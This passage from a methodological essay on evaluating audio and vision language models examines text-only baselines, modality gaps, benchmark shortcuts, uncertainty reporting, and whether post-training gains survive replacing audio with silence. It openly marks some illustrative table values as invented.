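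*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes between noise from the choice of questions and noise in the model's answers. Rerunning a model with new random seeds reveals only the second kind. To reduce it, Miller suggests averaging several answers to each question and treating the average as one observation. In an example where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, averaging four answers per question halves the variance of the score, and averaging more can reduce it by at most two thirds in total. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, just to get steadier scores, because that changes the model's behavior.

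*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical standard errors in language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small, so the true errors are about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

One reason may be that an ordinary interval doesn't account for choices such as the order of the options. Kimi-Audio's score on MMAU ranged from 58.9% to 71.1% over the 24 orders, far more than its sampling error of about 3 points either way. The highest score came from the benchmark's original order, which most evaluators use. If the options are in that order for a run with audio but shuffled for a run without it, part of the gap between the two scores will come from the shuffling.

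Reports should also give the gap for each question type. On MMAU-Pro, a harder successor to MMAU, Foo and colleagues' models lost 24.7 points without audio on speech questions but only 2.9 on the 1,047 questions about sounds. The overall gap for multiple-choice questions was 14.0 points, which is far from both. Small categories need more caution. *What Does LALM Post-training Learn?* reports that one method's Silence Gain on MMAR's "signal" questions was 1.6 points, with a spread of ±11.0 over three training runs. Judging by the scores, this category has only 43 questions.

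### What to publish

Audio papers have often compared their models with random guessing. López and colleagues conclude that random choice "should not be treated as a baseline" for audio models, because it is too easy to beat. On MMAU, the text-only model Gemma-3-27B scored 48.3%, against 25.7% for random choice. Qwen-Audio-Chat, which takes audio input, scored 43.1%, about 17 points above random choice but about 5 below the text-only model.

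A reader therefore needs several baselines next to the full score. The table below shows what a complete report could look like for Audio-Flamingo-3 on test-mini. The scores come from Foo and colleagues, except the score for the most frequent choice, which comes from the original MMAU paper. A dagger (†) marks invented values.

| System | Score (%) | 95% interval | No usable answer, out of 1,000 |
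| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance | 25.0 | none | none |
| Most frequent choice | 25.5 | none | none |
| Text backbone (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) | 45.5 | 42.4 to 48.6 | 9† |
| Strong text-only model (Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct) | 50.8 | 47.7 to 53.9 | 3† |
| Audio-Flamingo-3 without audio | 60.9 | 57.9 to 63.9 | 14† |
| Audio-Flamingo-3 with audio | 75.0 | 72.3 to 77.7 | 2† |
| Modality gap, in points | 14.1 | 11.2 to 17.0† | |
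| Chance-corrected ratio | 72 | 66 to 77† | |

The last two intervals assume an invented item-level table, in which the model answers 55.9%† of the questions correctly both with and without audio, 19.1%† only with audio, 5.0%† only without audio and 20.0%† in neither condition. The model's score of 75.0% with audio is 50.0 points above chance, 29.5 above the text backbone, 24.2 above the strong text-only model and 14.1 above its own score without audio. A paper that prints only the first of these comparisons can make audio appear to contribute more than three times as much as a paper that prints only the last.

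The text backbone and the multimodal model without its non-text input need separate rows, because multimodal training can raise or lower a model's text-only score. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) found that the vision model LLaVA did consistently worse than its backbone, Vicuna, on ordinary text questions.

The table also needs notes that let someone else repeat the runs:

- the version of the benchmark, and how many questions and how many different images or recordings it has
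- the exact prompts for every condition, including any system prompt
- how the evaluator removed the input
- how the scoring program extracted answers and treated refusals
- the order of the options, the sampling temperature and the number of runs
- the scores with and without the input for each question type

The removal method belongs on this list because it can change the result substantially. *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (2025) tests whether models understand words such as "mine" and "yours". On one task, GPT-4o scored 70.3% with no image, 63.3% with an empty image and 26.6% with an unrelated one. Llama-4-Scout scored lowest with no image (39.1%), higher with an empty image (42.2%) and highest with an unrelated one (48.4%).

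Refusals and unusable answers matter just as much. In *Can Multimodal LLMs See Materials Clearly?* (2025), a benchmark of images from materials science, Llama-4-Maverick lost 20.47 points without the images, about as much as the other models. But its score without them was 5.93%, far below random guessing, and the paper explains that the model mostly failed to follow the instructions. The gap therefore reflects the format of its answers more than its ability to interpret the images.

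Two further rows are useful for benchmark designers. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish vision benchmark, includes a run with the image and options but no question, to check whether the options alone give away the answer. *GroupToM-Bench* (2026), a test of social understanding, tested people as well as models without the images. GPT-4o lost 1.9 points on average, which the paper treats as a sign of "severe visual blindness". But people lost only 4.0 points, so the images can't have been very important for these questions. Readers could not have noticed this without the human scores.

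### What researchers recommend and what they do

Several papers recommend making these comparisons routine. Foo and colleagues want benchmark designers to report text-only baselines and model developers to compare performance with and without audio. Asadi and colleagues call for running models with each input removed as a standard diagnostic, and for metrics based on the difference between the scores. Brown and colleagues want designers to train a text-only model on the test before release. Miller recommends reporting the number of questions and the standard error with each score, and reporting question-by-question differences whenever a paper compares two models. *Fusion or Confusion?* (2025), which compares methods for combining different kinds of data, recommends that researchers tune simple baselines as carefully as their own method. An untuned baseline would make a new method's gain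 look larger.

Many benchmark papers already include a run without the image, and some give an interval. *Mr.LHDR* (2026), a benchmark of long research tasks, scores each step in a chain of evidence as well as the final answer. Adding images raised Qwen3-VL-235B's score for the steps from 26.9% to 39.3%, a gain of 12.4 points (interval 6.9 to 18.3). *ScienceArena* (2026), which uses problems from science olympiads, reports a gap of 22.90 points (interval 20.02 to 25.77), but from only 12 questions, chosen because they depend on an image. The interval is so narrow that it probably reflects variation between models or repeated runs, and a different set of 12 questions could give a very different gap.

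*ScienceArena* also tests models with an accurate written description in place of the image, a condition other benchmarks could copy. The models scored 71.73% with the description, 72.75% with the image and 49.85% with neither. On these questions, the models needed the information in the images but could use it almost as well in words.

*Clinical value claims in multimodal AI outpace supporting evidence* (Feng, 2026) found that reporting in medicine had become less complete. The audit covered 177 studies of models that predict a patient's diagnosis or outcome from several kinds of data, such as scans and laboratory results. In an older group, 69.1% of studies tested a separate model for each data source, compared with an estimated 46.0% of studies from 2025 and 2026. Fewer than half of the studies in each group gave an uncertainty estimate for the gain from combining sources. Feng also calculated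 that if the studies that tested every source had left out the strongest single-source model, their average gain in AUROC would have risen from 0.046 to 0.108.

Version 0.6 of LMMs-Eval, an open-source toolkit for evaluating multimodal models, made the statistics easier by adding confidence intervals, clustered standard errors and paired comparisons. The paired comparison works for one model's answers with and without images, although the release notes present it as a way to compare a model with a competitor such as Gemini 3.0 Pro and don't describe a text-only baseline.

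Public leaderboards usually show less. Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* (2026) lists accuracy, cost and response time. On September 1, 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 was first with 90.64%, and Claude Opus 5 was second with 89.88%. If the scores come from 1,730 questions, as in the set Asadi and colleagues used, each is uncertain by about 1.4 points either way, and the order of the two models could easily be due to chance. The leaderboard also doesn't show what either model would score without the images.

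Model developers have been slow to report uncertainty. Miller cites the Llama 3 technical report as an exception for including confidence intervals, although some were probably too narrow because they did not account for clustering. According to Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, the dominant practice is still to report one accuracy figure per model without testing whether differences between models could be noise.

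*Evaluate Vision-Independent Performance Floor (Blind Baselines)*, sanggusti's proposal for the Tiny Aya Vision model, suggests getting a text-only baseline by testing the text backbone on five benchmarks before any training with images begins. The project would then subtract those scores from the finished model's and report the difference as "vision gain". That would be better than reporting accuracy alone, but the difference would also include whatever the model learns during training about how visual questions are worded.

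## What a high or low text-only score proves

Without audio, Audio-Flamingo-3 keeps 72% of its above-chance score on MMAU. This proves that many of the questions don't require listening, but it doesn't show whether the model uses the recording when it has one. On MMAU's moo item, for example, a model that recognizes a cow's call and also knows what "moo" means would answer "cow" with or without the clip. The item-level table has the same limit, since a model may use the audio on a question that it can also answer correctly without it.

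Researchers often call a model that receives only part of each item a partial-input baseline. According to *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of how AI judges explain the failures of AI agents, a successful partial-input baseline "shows that a cue exists, not that models use ...".

### Models that use what they could ignore

The clearest evidence for this distinction comes from natural language inference, the task of judging how a premise bears on a hypothesis. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) trained one copy of the language model RoBERTa on complete SNLI examples and another on the hypotheses alone. The full-input model scored 91% and the hypothesis-only model 70%, so the full-input model could have ignored the premise on most examples.

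To find out whether a model relied on the hypothesis, the researchers chose examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labeled correctly. They then rewrote each premise by hand so that the correct label changed, and left the hypothesis as it was. For example, one hypothesis says that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise contradicts it, because she is walking the ox in a green field. The new premise supports it, because the ox is carrying her through the Sahara. A model that relied on the hypothesis would keep its old answer and get the edited example wrong.

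The model trained on complete examples got about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI examples right, and about 75% of 300 from a related task. It therefore used the premise far more than the hypothesis-only score suggested. But its accuracy varied with the type of edit. It was 90% when a contradicting premise became a supporting one, and only 42% when a neutral premise did. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a high partial-input score is a warning, not proof, that a model ignores the rest of the input.

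Their result comes from one model and two text datasets. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues ran a broader check on ten datasets, two of them with images, in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023). They replaced one part of each item, such as the premise, with the same part of another item chosen at random. An unrelated premise neither supports nor contradicts the hypothesis, so a model that had originally predicted support or contradiction should change its answer. They define the model's attentiveness as the share of answers that change.

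Whether models ignored part of the input depended mostly on the dataset. On three reading-comprehension datasets, partial-input models beat the majority answer by 32 to 71 points, yet full-input models changed more than 95% of their answers when part of the input was swapped. On MNLI, an inference dataset, partial-input models beat the majority answer by only 20 to 30 points, but full-input models changed just 47 to 82% of their answers. A high partial-input score was therefore a poor guide to whether full-input models used the whole input.

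Accuracy was also a poor guide to attentiveness. When Elazar and colleagues gave GPT-3 more worked examples from MNLI in its prompt, its accuracy rose but its attentiveness fell from 92.9% to 62.0%.

### Why a score near chance doesn't clear a benchmark

A partial-input baseline can only find patterns in the part of the input it receives. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built two versions of SNLI to show what such a baseline can miss.

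For the first version, they made three copies of every example, one with each label, and replaced the premise with the label. A hypothesis-only model gets the same sentence with three different answers, so it can't beat chance, while a model that gets the premise can copy the answer from it.

A premise-only baseline would detect that, so in the second version neither half reveals the label on its own. Each premise gets one code word (A, C or E), each hypothesis gets another (B, D or F), and the pair determines the label.

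| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Premise has A | supports | neither | contradicts |
| Premise has C | contradicts | supports | neither |
| Premise has E | neither | contradicts | supports |

Each label appears once in every row and every column, so knowing only one code word leaves all three labels equally likely. Someone who knows both code words can look up the label without understanding either sentence. Each code word alone gives zero bits of information about the label, and the two together give the log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits needed to identify it.

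A vision benchmark could also have a shortcut that requires both the text and the image. Suppose half the photographs in a yes-or-no test have a watermark, and half the questions begin "Is there" while the rest begin "Can you see". The answer is "yes" for a watermarked photograph with "Is there" or an unmarked one with "Can you see", and "no" otherwise. If the four combinations are equally common, a model can't beat 50% using only the opening words or only the watermark, but a model that uses both can score 100% without recognizing any objects.

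These examples are artificial, but Feng and colleagues also found a milder case in the real SNLI. A classifier based on the language model BERT scored 70.1% with the hypothesis alone and 74.6% when they added the last noun of the premise. By their calculation, the classifier with the added noun solved 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model got wrong. For instance, given the word "camera", it correctly decided that "The young boy is crying" contradicts the premise. In the training data, children in sentences with "camera" tend to be smiling at it. Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because the word looks useless to a person. That seems a little harsh, since people do smile at cameras, but the classifier saw only one word of the premise.

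Filtering a benchmark with partial-input models offers limited protection. The designers of SWAG, a test of common sense, chose wrong answers that fooled a group of such models and other simple classifiers. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) reports that the best early score was 59%, but BERT soon reached 86%. Feng and colleagues suspect that BERT used patterns the filters had missed, although a high score alone isn't enough to show that.

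A low score also says little about stronger or better-trained baselines, as Qwen2-7B's gain from training on VSI-Bench's text showed.

A near-chance text-only score is more informative about the model than about the benchmark. DeSTA-2.5 does little better than guessing on MMAU without audio and far better with it, so it must be using information in the recordings. The scores don't show whether it uses the sound the question is about or an incidental cue, like a watermark in an image.

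### Shortcuts in the image

If a model can answer from the image and the options alone, a text-only baseline won't reveal it. Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-modal Data Spectrum*, looked for such shortcuts in 23 visual question-answering benchmarks. They combined the answers of three models from the Cambrian-1 family by majority vote and compared four conditions:

- the original image and question
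- the original image with a question from another item
- the original question with an image from another item
- an image and a question that both come from other items, as a random baseline

The second condition is the image-only baseline. It apparently keeps the item's answer options, which can be enough for a model to answer from the image without the question. In one example, a model correctly identifies a symbiotic relationship from a picture, although the question is about something else. An item with a photograph of a dog and the options "dog", "lamp", "bicycle" and "tree" would have the same weakness, because only one option is in the picture.

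On MMBench, a general vision benchmark, the image-only score was 41 points above the random baseline. Madaan and colleagues also found image-only shortcuts in MMStar, MMMU-Pro, TextVQA, SEED-Bench and several other benchmarks. MMStar was screened against text-only answers, but that screening doesn't check whether a model needs the question.

Only four of the 23 benchmarks (MME, POPE, COCO and V*) mostly required both the image and the text. POPE and MME do this by asking questions with opposite answers about the same image, so a model that ignores the question gets one of them wrong. Even a benchmark with a low overall text-only score can have a category where text alone is enough for many questions. On COCO, the text-only score was barely above chance overall but substantial for questions about relative location.

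Madaan and colleagues say that many benchmarks designed to reduce text-only shortcuts have "inadvertently amplified" image-only ones. They found image-only shortcuts in the finished benchmarks but didn't compare each benchmark with its unfiltered questions. Still, filtering could have this effect. Suppose a model can answer 40 of 100 questions from the text alone and 40 from the image alone, with 10 in both groups. Removing the 40 it can answer from the text leaves 60 questions, 30 of which it can answer from the image alone. The share with an image-only shortcut has risen from 40% to 50%.

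Image-only and text-only shortcuts inflate different claims. A model that picks "dog" because it sees a dog gives fair evidence of object recognition, but not of the ability to find the detail that a question asks about. Madaan and colleagues want image-only, text-only and random baselines reported next to the full score. Chance-level scores on all three would be reassuring, but the code words in SNLI would also pass that test.

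### When prior knowledge is part of the skill

Schwartz and Stanovsky object to treating every pattern that helps a model guess as a defect. They argue that people need default assumptions because most situations leave a lot unsaid. If someone asks who the president of the U.S. is, a sensible listener names the current one. The right answer changes if the conversation is about 2019 or *The West Wing*. A dataset that removed all such defaults would make models less likely to learn them. Their argument was about training data for language tasks, but it also applies to tests.

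An expert reading an image also relies on base rates. Suppose a sign on an X-ray is nine times as common in patients with a disease as in patients without it. If 10% of patients have the disease, the odds of disease are 1 to 9 before the radiologist sees the sign and 1 to 1 afterward, a probability of 50%. If only 1% of patients have it, the same sign raises the probability to about 8%. A radiologist who ignored the base rate would make worse diagnoses.

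Brown and colleagues take a stricter view and count even true knowledge of the world as a shortcut if it can replace the image in a test of vision. Which view is right depends on the claim. If a hospital wants to know how often a system's answers will be correct for its own patients, knowledge of base rates should count and the full score is the relevant one, but only if the test has the same base rates as the hospital. If a developer claims that the system can read X-rays, Brown and colleagues are right, because the points it could earn from base rates alone are no evidence for that claim, since the radiologist in the X-ray example combines the base rate with the image and doesn't replace one with the other. The argument for counting knowledge of the world doesn't extend to patterns that exist only in an answer key, such as the clocks that always come fourth in VSI-Bench, because knowing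 them is of no use outside the test.

A similar dispute exists over text benchmarks. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 language models the answer options of exam questions without the questions. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, a test of grade-school science. The models' written reasoning contained some superficial tricks, such as picking the "messiest" number, but the models also recalled facts, ruled out false statements and tried to work out the missing question. When they tried to work out the question on ARC, their guess matched the real one 83% of the time if they chose the right option and 9% of the time if they chose a wrong one.

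Balepur and colleagues conclude that partial-input success isn't always a flaw. They treat the models' written reasoning as weak evidence because it may not reflect how a model chose its answer. They also can't rule out that the models had seen the questions in training. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) found that guessing the missing question couldn't fully explain partial-input scores in earlier models.

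Their conclusion is reasonable for a science test, because ruling out the claim that spiders eat grass takes some knowledge of science. It doesn't carry over to a test of perception, because a model that works out what a missing picture probably shows may be reasoning well, but it isn't perceiving the picture. Asadi and colleagues' mirages show how confidently models can describe pictures they haven't been given.

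### Testing whether a model used the input

To find out whether a particular model used the image or audio, an evaluator has to change that input and see whether the answers change, most simply with a swap test. On VQA v2, the balanced version of the original VQA benchmark, the vision model BLIP changed 65.1% of its answers when Elazar and colleagues swapped the image and 89.6% when they swapped the question. They describe the model as more attentive to images, but by their own definition it was more attentive to the questions.

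Part of the difference comes from the test. In a manual check of 25 image swaps, the old answer was still correct in four, mostly because "no" was right for both images. Even a model that always used the image correctly would therefore change only about 84% of its answers. Evaluators should choose replacements that change the correct answer and check that the model gives the new one. Lotfinia and colleagues' tests with chest X-rays show that swaps also work on specialized models. But a changed answer shows only that the model reacted to something in the input, which could be a watermark.

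The reverse test keeps the evidence and changes the suspected cue. *Auditing Failure Attribution* moves a cue within records of agents' work and leaves the error where it was. For the moo item, an evaluator could replace "moo sound" with "animal sound" and keep the recording. If a model then stops answering "cow", it had been relying on the word "moo".

Occlusion can show which part of the input matters. The evaluator covers the object a question is about, or silences the seconds in which a sound occurs, and then does the same to a part of equal size that should be irrelevant. If accuracy falls only in the first case, the model was using the right evidence. The second case is necessary because any damage to an image can affect a model's answers.

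The most direct test uses items whose correct answer contradicts the language prior, meaning the answer the text alone suggests. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces ViLP, a benchmark of 300 questions with three images each, most of them computer-generated. One image fits the answer the question suggests, and the other two don't. For example, a question about the tall animal with the longest neck suggests a giraffe, but one image shows an elephant with a very long neck. A misleading fact before each question strengthens the expectation. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

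| | Image fits the expectation | Image contradicts it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, text only | 92.33 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | 91.00 | 66.17 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.33 | 70.00 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 81.00 | 35.33 |
| People | 99.67 | 98.33 |

GPT-4o must be using the images on the second kind of item, because it gets two thirds of them right while text-only answers score zero. On the first kind, it does slightly better without the images, which on its own would suggest that it doesn't use them. All of these models are from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may do much better.

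When Luo and colleagues blurred or pixelated the images, scores on the contradicting items fell quickly, while scores on the other items stayed around 50%. One would expect this if models rely on the text when the images are unclear.

A model can answer a ViLP question incorrectly for reasons other than relying on its language prior. Cambrian-1-8B scored 8.67% on the items that contradict the prior, but it often failed to answer in one word as instructed. Counting its longer answers that were correct in context would raise its score to 47.92%. Evaluators should therefore count how many of the wrong answers match the one the prior predicts.

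*DEAF* (2026) applies the same idea to speech, with more than 2,700 clips. The emotion in the voice, the background noise or the speaker's identity conflicts with the words, as when a young boy's voice reads a sentence that suggests an elderly woman. On the versions without misleading prompts, the seven models identified the emotion in 0.4 to 14.6% of the conflicting clips and the background in 0.7 to 14.3%. They did better on the speaker's age and gender, scoring up to 72.8%. Audio-Flamingo-3 scored 14.6% on emotion, 7.9% on background and 66.4% on the speaker, so it can use a recording, but how much it does so depends on the question.

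The paper argues that the models detect the conflicting sounds but don't rely on them. It bases this on a sensitivity score, which compares clips where the voice matches the words with clips where it doesn't. The score counts how often a judge's label changes between categories such as "correct" and "trap", an answer that follows the words. But a model that reads only the words would give the same answer to both clips, and the judge would label it "correct" on the matching clip and "trap" on the conflicting one. The model would therefore get a perfect sensitivity score without using the audio. GPT-4o-Audio's results on emotion, with 94.0% sensitivity and 0.4% accuracy, are close to that pattern. Comparing the model's answers instead of the judge's labels would avoid the problem.

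*DEAF* has no human scores either, and most of its speech is synthetic, so some of the emotions may be hard for anyone to recognize. Separate scores for neutral sentences without a misleading prompt would help show whether a model fails to detect the emotion in the voice or detects it but answers based on the words.

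## Audio cases: scores and training gains that survive silence

Foo and colleagues tested eight audio models on three benchmarks without the recordings, and gave the same questions to the models' text backbones. The table shows average accuracy in percent. For MMAU-Pro, it covers only the multiple-choice questions.

| Benchmark | Chance | Text backbones | Models without audio | Models with audio | Share kept without audio |
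| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMAU (test-mini) | 25.0 | 37.4 | 44.6 | 68.6 | 65.1 |
| MMAR | 25.0 | 30.4 | 34.2 | 56.5 | 60.5 |
| MMAU-Pro | 25.9 | 29.5 | 36.0 | 50.0 | 72.1 |

The last column includes points from guessing. After correction for chance, the models keep about 45% of their score on MMAU, 42% on MMAU-Pro and at most 29% on MMAR. López and colleagues also found that text alone helps little on MMAR. Their three text-only models scored between 32.2% and 35.8%, compared with 33.0% for random choice.

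Without audio, the models still scored higher on average than their backbones on all three benchmarks, with a gap of 7.2 points on MMAU. The gap between Audio-Flamingo-3 and its backbone therefore fits a wider pattern, although unusable answers from some backbones may explain part of the difference.

Speech questions depend on the recording more than sound or music questions do. On MMAU, removing the audio lowered the models' scores by 27.7 points on speech, 25.6 on sounds and 18.8 on music. This makes sense, because someone who hasn't heard a conversation can't easily work out what was said, but may well know which instruments are common in folk music. On MMAU-Pro, the loss on sound questions was only 2.9 points.

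On the 625 open-ended questions in MMAU-Pro, the models scored slightly higher without audio (67.9%) than with it (66.0%). Foo and colleagues suggest that audio can distract a model. Another possibility is that the language model grading these answers credits any plausible reply.

Foo and colleagues also cut each recording into two to five equal parts and gave the models one part at a time. With half a recording, the models kept 98% of their accuracy on MMAU's music questions, 94% on sounds and 86% on speech. The paper also reports that a single part was enough for about 96% of the questions that a model got right only with audio. This result is weaker evidence, because it counts a question if the model got it right with any of the parts. On a four-option question, a model that guesses independently each time would be right at least once in five parts 76% of the time, and at least once in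 all 14 parts (2 + 3 + 4 + 5) 98% of the time.

### Music questions and the role of the backbone

MuChoMusic's answer options can reveal a lot about the correct answer, and the best text-only model scored 56.4% on the benchmark. One question asks which genre best describes a piece, and the options are "Acoustic folk", "Techno", "Features acoustic guitars" and "Indie Folk". Ten of the 11 text-only models that Zang and colleagues tested correctly chose indie folk. The benchmark's design includes a distractor that is true of the music but doesn't answer the question. Here, models can infer from that distractor that the piece has acoustic guitars, so it is unlikely to be techno.

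OpenMU, a music model built on Llama 3 8B, scored lower on MuChoMusic with the music than Llama 3 8B did without it. The comparison isn't quite even, because Zang and colleagues told the text-only models to guess and to think step by step, but took the audio models' scores from earlier papers. When they replaced the music with noise for the other audio models, those models still scored well above chance, and one improved. With new wrong answer choices, the text-only models later scored close to chance.

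Rewording the answer options can also change scores when the recording stays the same. López and colleagues tested models on seven versions of MMAR, the original and six in which they reworded only the correct answers. Audio Flamingo 2 scored 45.5% on the original and averaged 63.2% across all seven. When they reworded only the wrong options, its average was 27.9%. The reworded options tended to be longer, and Audio Flamingo 2 picked the longest option about half the time.

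Lu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *How Auditory Knowledge in LLM Backbones Shapes Audio Language Models*, built eight audio models with the same audio encoder and recordings, changing only the backbone. They trained only the connection between encoder and backbone. The models' scores on MMAU ranged from 56.4% to 66.6%, so a new audio model can beat an older one by ten points without a better encoder or more audio data. This doesn't show that the models ignored the audio, since a backbone that knows more about sound may make better use of what the encoder provides.

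### Benchmarks that look different

Removing the sound has a much larger effect on some newer tests. *BEANS-Next and ROOTS* (2026) includes questions about whether an animal is present in a recording. On the bird questions, Qwen3-Omni scored 90.0% with the real audio and 50.0% with noise. A constant answer would also score 50.0% if "yes" and "no" are correct equally often.

On *MedMosaic* (2026), a medical audio benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 60.5% to 38.1% without the recordings. Audio Flamingo 3's score fell only from 24.1% to 21.0%, but it was already so low with the audio that it had little room to drop.

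*UA-Bench* (2026) tests the recognition of underwater sounds. No model lost more than 4.7 points when silence replaced the recordings, and Voxtral-Mini scored 1.4 points higher with silence. But Audio-Flamingo-Next, for example, identified only 8.1% of the sounds with the audio and 5.7% with silence. Because both scores are so low, the small gap suggests that the model can't do the task. If both scores were high, it would suggest that the text gives away answers.

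### Questions to which the audio contributes nothing

*Measuring Audio's Impact on Correctness* scores how a recording affects whether a given model answers a given question correctly. The audio contribution is 1 if the model is right only with the recording, −1 if it is right only with 30 seconds of silence, and 0 if the result is the same either way. A score of 0 can therefore mean that the model was right both times or wrong both times, and the study focuses mainly on questions it got right both times.

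With silence, the five models in the study averaged 49.8% on MMAU, 36.6% on MMAR and 37.8% on MMSU, a benchmark of spoken language. The MMAR figure is probably too high because it includes an overall score of 46.5% for Kimi-Audio, which is impossible given the model's scores in the benchmark's four categories. Another table in the paper gives 40.5%, which would lower the average to 35.4%.

The researchers then applied a similar test to AudioMCQ, their own set of 571,118 multiple-choice training questions. A language model, Qwen3-235B, had written the questions from descriptions of the recordings. Its instructions included the requirement that "the question cannot be solved by a language model without audio input". Even so, for 54.8% of the questions, at least two of three audio models answered correctly when given silence instead of the recording. The share was 75.5% for questions from CompA-R,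 a dataset meant to test reasoning about audio, and 26.7% for questions from TACOS, which are about the order and timing of sounds.

Some of these questions are in the 54.8% by luck. If three models guess independently on a four-option question, at least two of them will be right 15.6% of the time. If we assume that the models either all know an answer or all guess, correcting for this would lower the share to about 46%. That is still a lot for questions whose writer had explicit instructions to avoid the problem.

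The study sorts the 54.8% into two types. Qwen3-235B classified 31.1% of these questions as having wording that gives away the answer. One asks which mechanical sound is "continuously present" and offers a revving motorcycle, a running engine, a passing train and screeching brakes. Only the engine would normally run continuously.

The paper attributes the other 68.9% to knowledge the models acquired in training. But that share is everything Qwen3-235B didn't put in the first type, so it also includes lucky guesses and any answers based on patterns in how the questions were written. One example asks what happens while a woman is talking. The correct answer is a repeated spraying sound, which general knowledge doesn't obviously favor over distractors such as a barking dog and a ringing phone.

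### Can a model improve at audio questions without audio?

Developers often train a finished audio model further on multiple-choice questions, a step called post-training. One popular method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model answers each question several times, each correct answer receives a reward of 1, and training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely. The reward depends only on the final answer, so a model gets the same reward whether it uses the audio or works out the answer from the text alone.

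In *Omni-R1*, Rouditchenko, Bhati and colleagues (2025) tested how much this training depends on sound. They trained two audio models with GRPO in three ways: on AVQA questions about recordings, with the audio; on the same questions without the audio; and on written science questions from ARC-Easy. They then tested each model on MMAU with and without audio.

| Model and training | Score with audio (%) | Score without audio (%) |
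| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-Audio, no GRPO | 52.7 | 30.5 |
| AVQA with audio | 63.2 | 44.6 |
| AVQA without audio | 58.8 | 42.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 60.2 | 42.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, no GRPO | 65.9 | 49.3 |
| AVQA with audio | 68.6 | 51.7 |
| AVQA without audio | 65.6 | 49.2 |
| ARC-Easy | 68.2 | 51.7 |

Training with audio raised Qwen2-Audio's score by 10.5 points when it was tested with audio and by 14.1 points when it was tested without. Training on science questions alone raised its score with audio by 7.5 points. Rouditchenko and colleagues conclude that most of the model's improvement came from better reasoning about text. Qwen2.5-Omni, which already did well without audio, gained much less.

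Training with audio still worked best for both models. For Qwen2.5-Omni, however, it beat training on the science questions by only 0.4 points, or four questions out of 1,000, which could easily be chance. The team's best model reached 71.3% after training on questions that ChatGPT wrote from descriptions of recordings. The comparison in the table doesn't include that model, so it doesn't show where the extra points came from.

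### Four training methods tested with silence

*What Does LALM Post-training Learn?* (LALM stands for large audio-language model) ran a broader version of this test in October 2026. The researchers trained two models, Qwen2-Audio-7B and the smaller Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, on the same set of 10,446 multiple-choice questions about recordings. They used four methods:

- supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on the correct options
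- rejection fine-tuning (RFT), which trains it on its own correct answers
- GRPO
- VCRL, a variant of GRPO that favors questions the model gets right on some attempts and wrong on others

They repeated each training run with three random seeds and tested the trained models with the real recordings and with silence of the same length. The table shows how many points each method added to the original model's score with the same type of audio.

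| Model and method | MMAU, audio | MMAU, silence | MMAR, audio | MMAR, silence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-Audio, SFT | 10.7 | 8.4 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Qwen2-Audio, RFT | 3.0 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2-Audio, GRPO | 14.8 | 11.2 | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2-Audio, VCRL | 12.4 | 11.0 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, SFT | 6.7 | 6.6 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, RFT | 2.3 | 2.1 | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, GRPO | 8.0 | 6.7 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
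| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, VCRL | 8.0 | 6.6 | 2.8 | 0.5 |

On MMAU, every method's gain with silence was at least three quarters of its gain with the recordings. Reporting only GRPO's 14.8-point gain would make it look as though the model had become much better at understanding audio.

The researchers also tested six published models to check whether the pattern came from their own training setup. Of two models built on Qwen2-Audio, R1-AQA gained 23.4 points on MMAU with audio and 17.2 with silence, and Audio-Reasoner gained 20.5 with audio and 18.4 with silence. A model trained on AudioMCQ gained 5.0 points with audio and 6.4 with silence, although the last stage of its training used only questions that most of the filtering models couldn't answer from silence.

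The size of these gains also depends on the starting score. The study measured R1-AQA's gain from a Qwen2-Audio score of 45.2%. Rouditchenko and colleagues got 52.7% from the same model on the original version of MMAU and put R1-AQA's gain at 12.9 points.

Two of the published models don't fit the pattern. Ke-Omni-R-7B gained 4.5 points on MMAU with audio and 1.6 with silence, and Omni-R1 gained 4.2 and 1.5, so silence removed almost two thirds of each gain. Rouditchenko and colleagues had found almost equal gains for Omni-R1, 2.7 points with audio and 2.4 without. The later study's scores match those for a revised version of MMAU, whose designers changed about a quarter of the questions and answers. The later study also replaced the audio with silence, while Rouditchenko and colleagues left it out. Either difference could affect the results when the gains are this small.

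Finally, the researchers replaced all the training recordings with silence and tested the models with real audio. GRPO still added 7.6 points to Qwen2-Audio's score on MMAU, about half of the 14.8 it added with real recordings. For Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, it added 4.0 points instead of 8.0. The models can't have learned anything new about sound from silence, so training can raise scores by at least this much without such learning.

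### Fewer invalid answers

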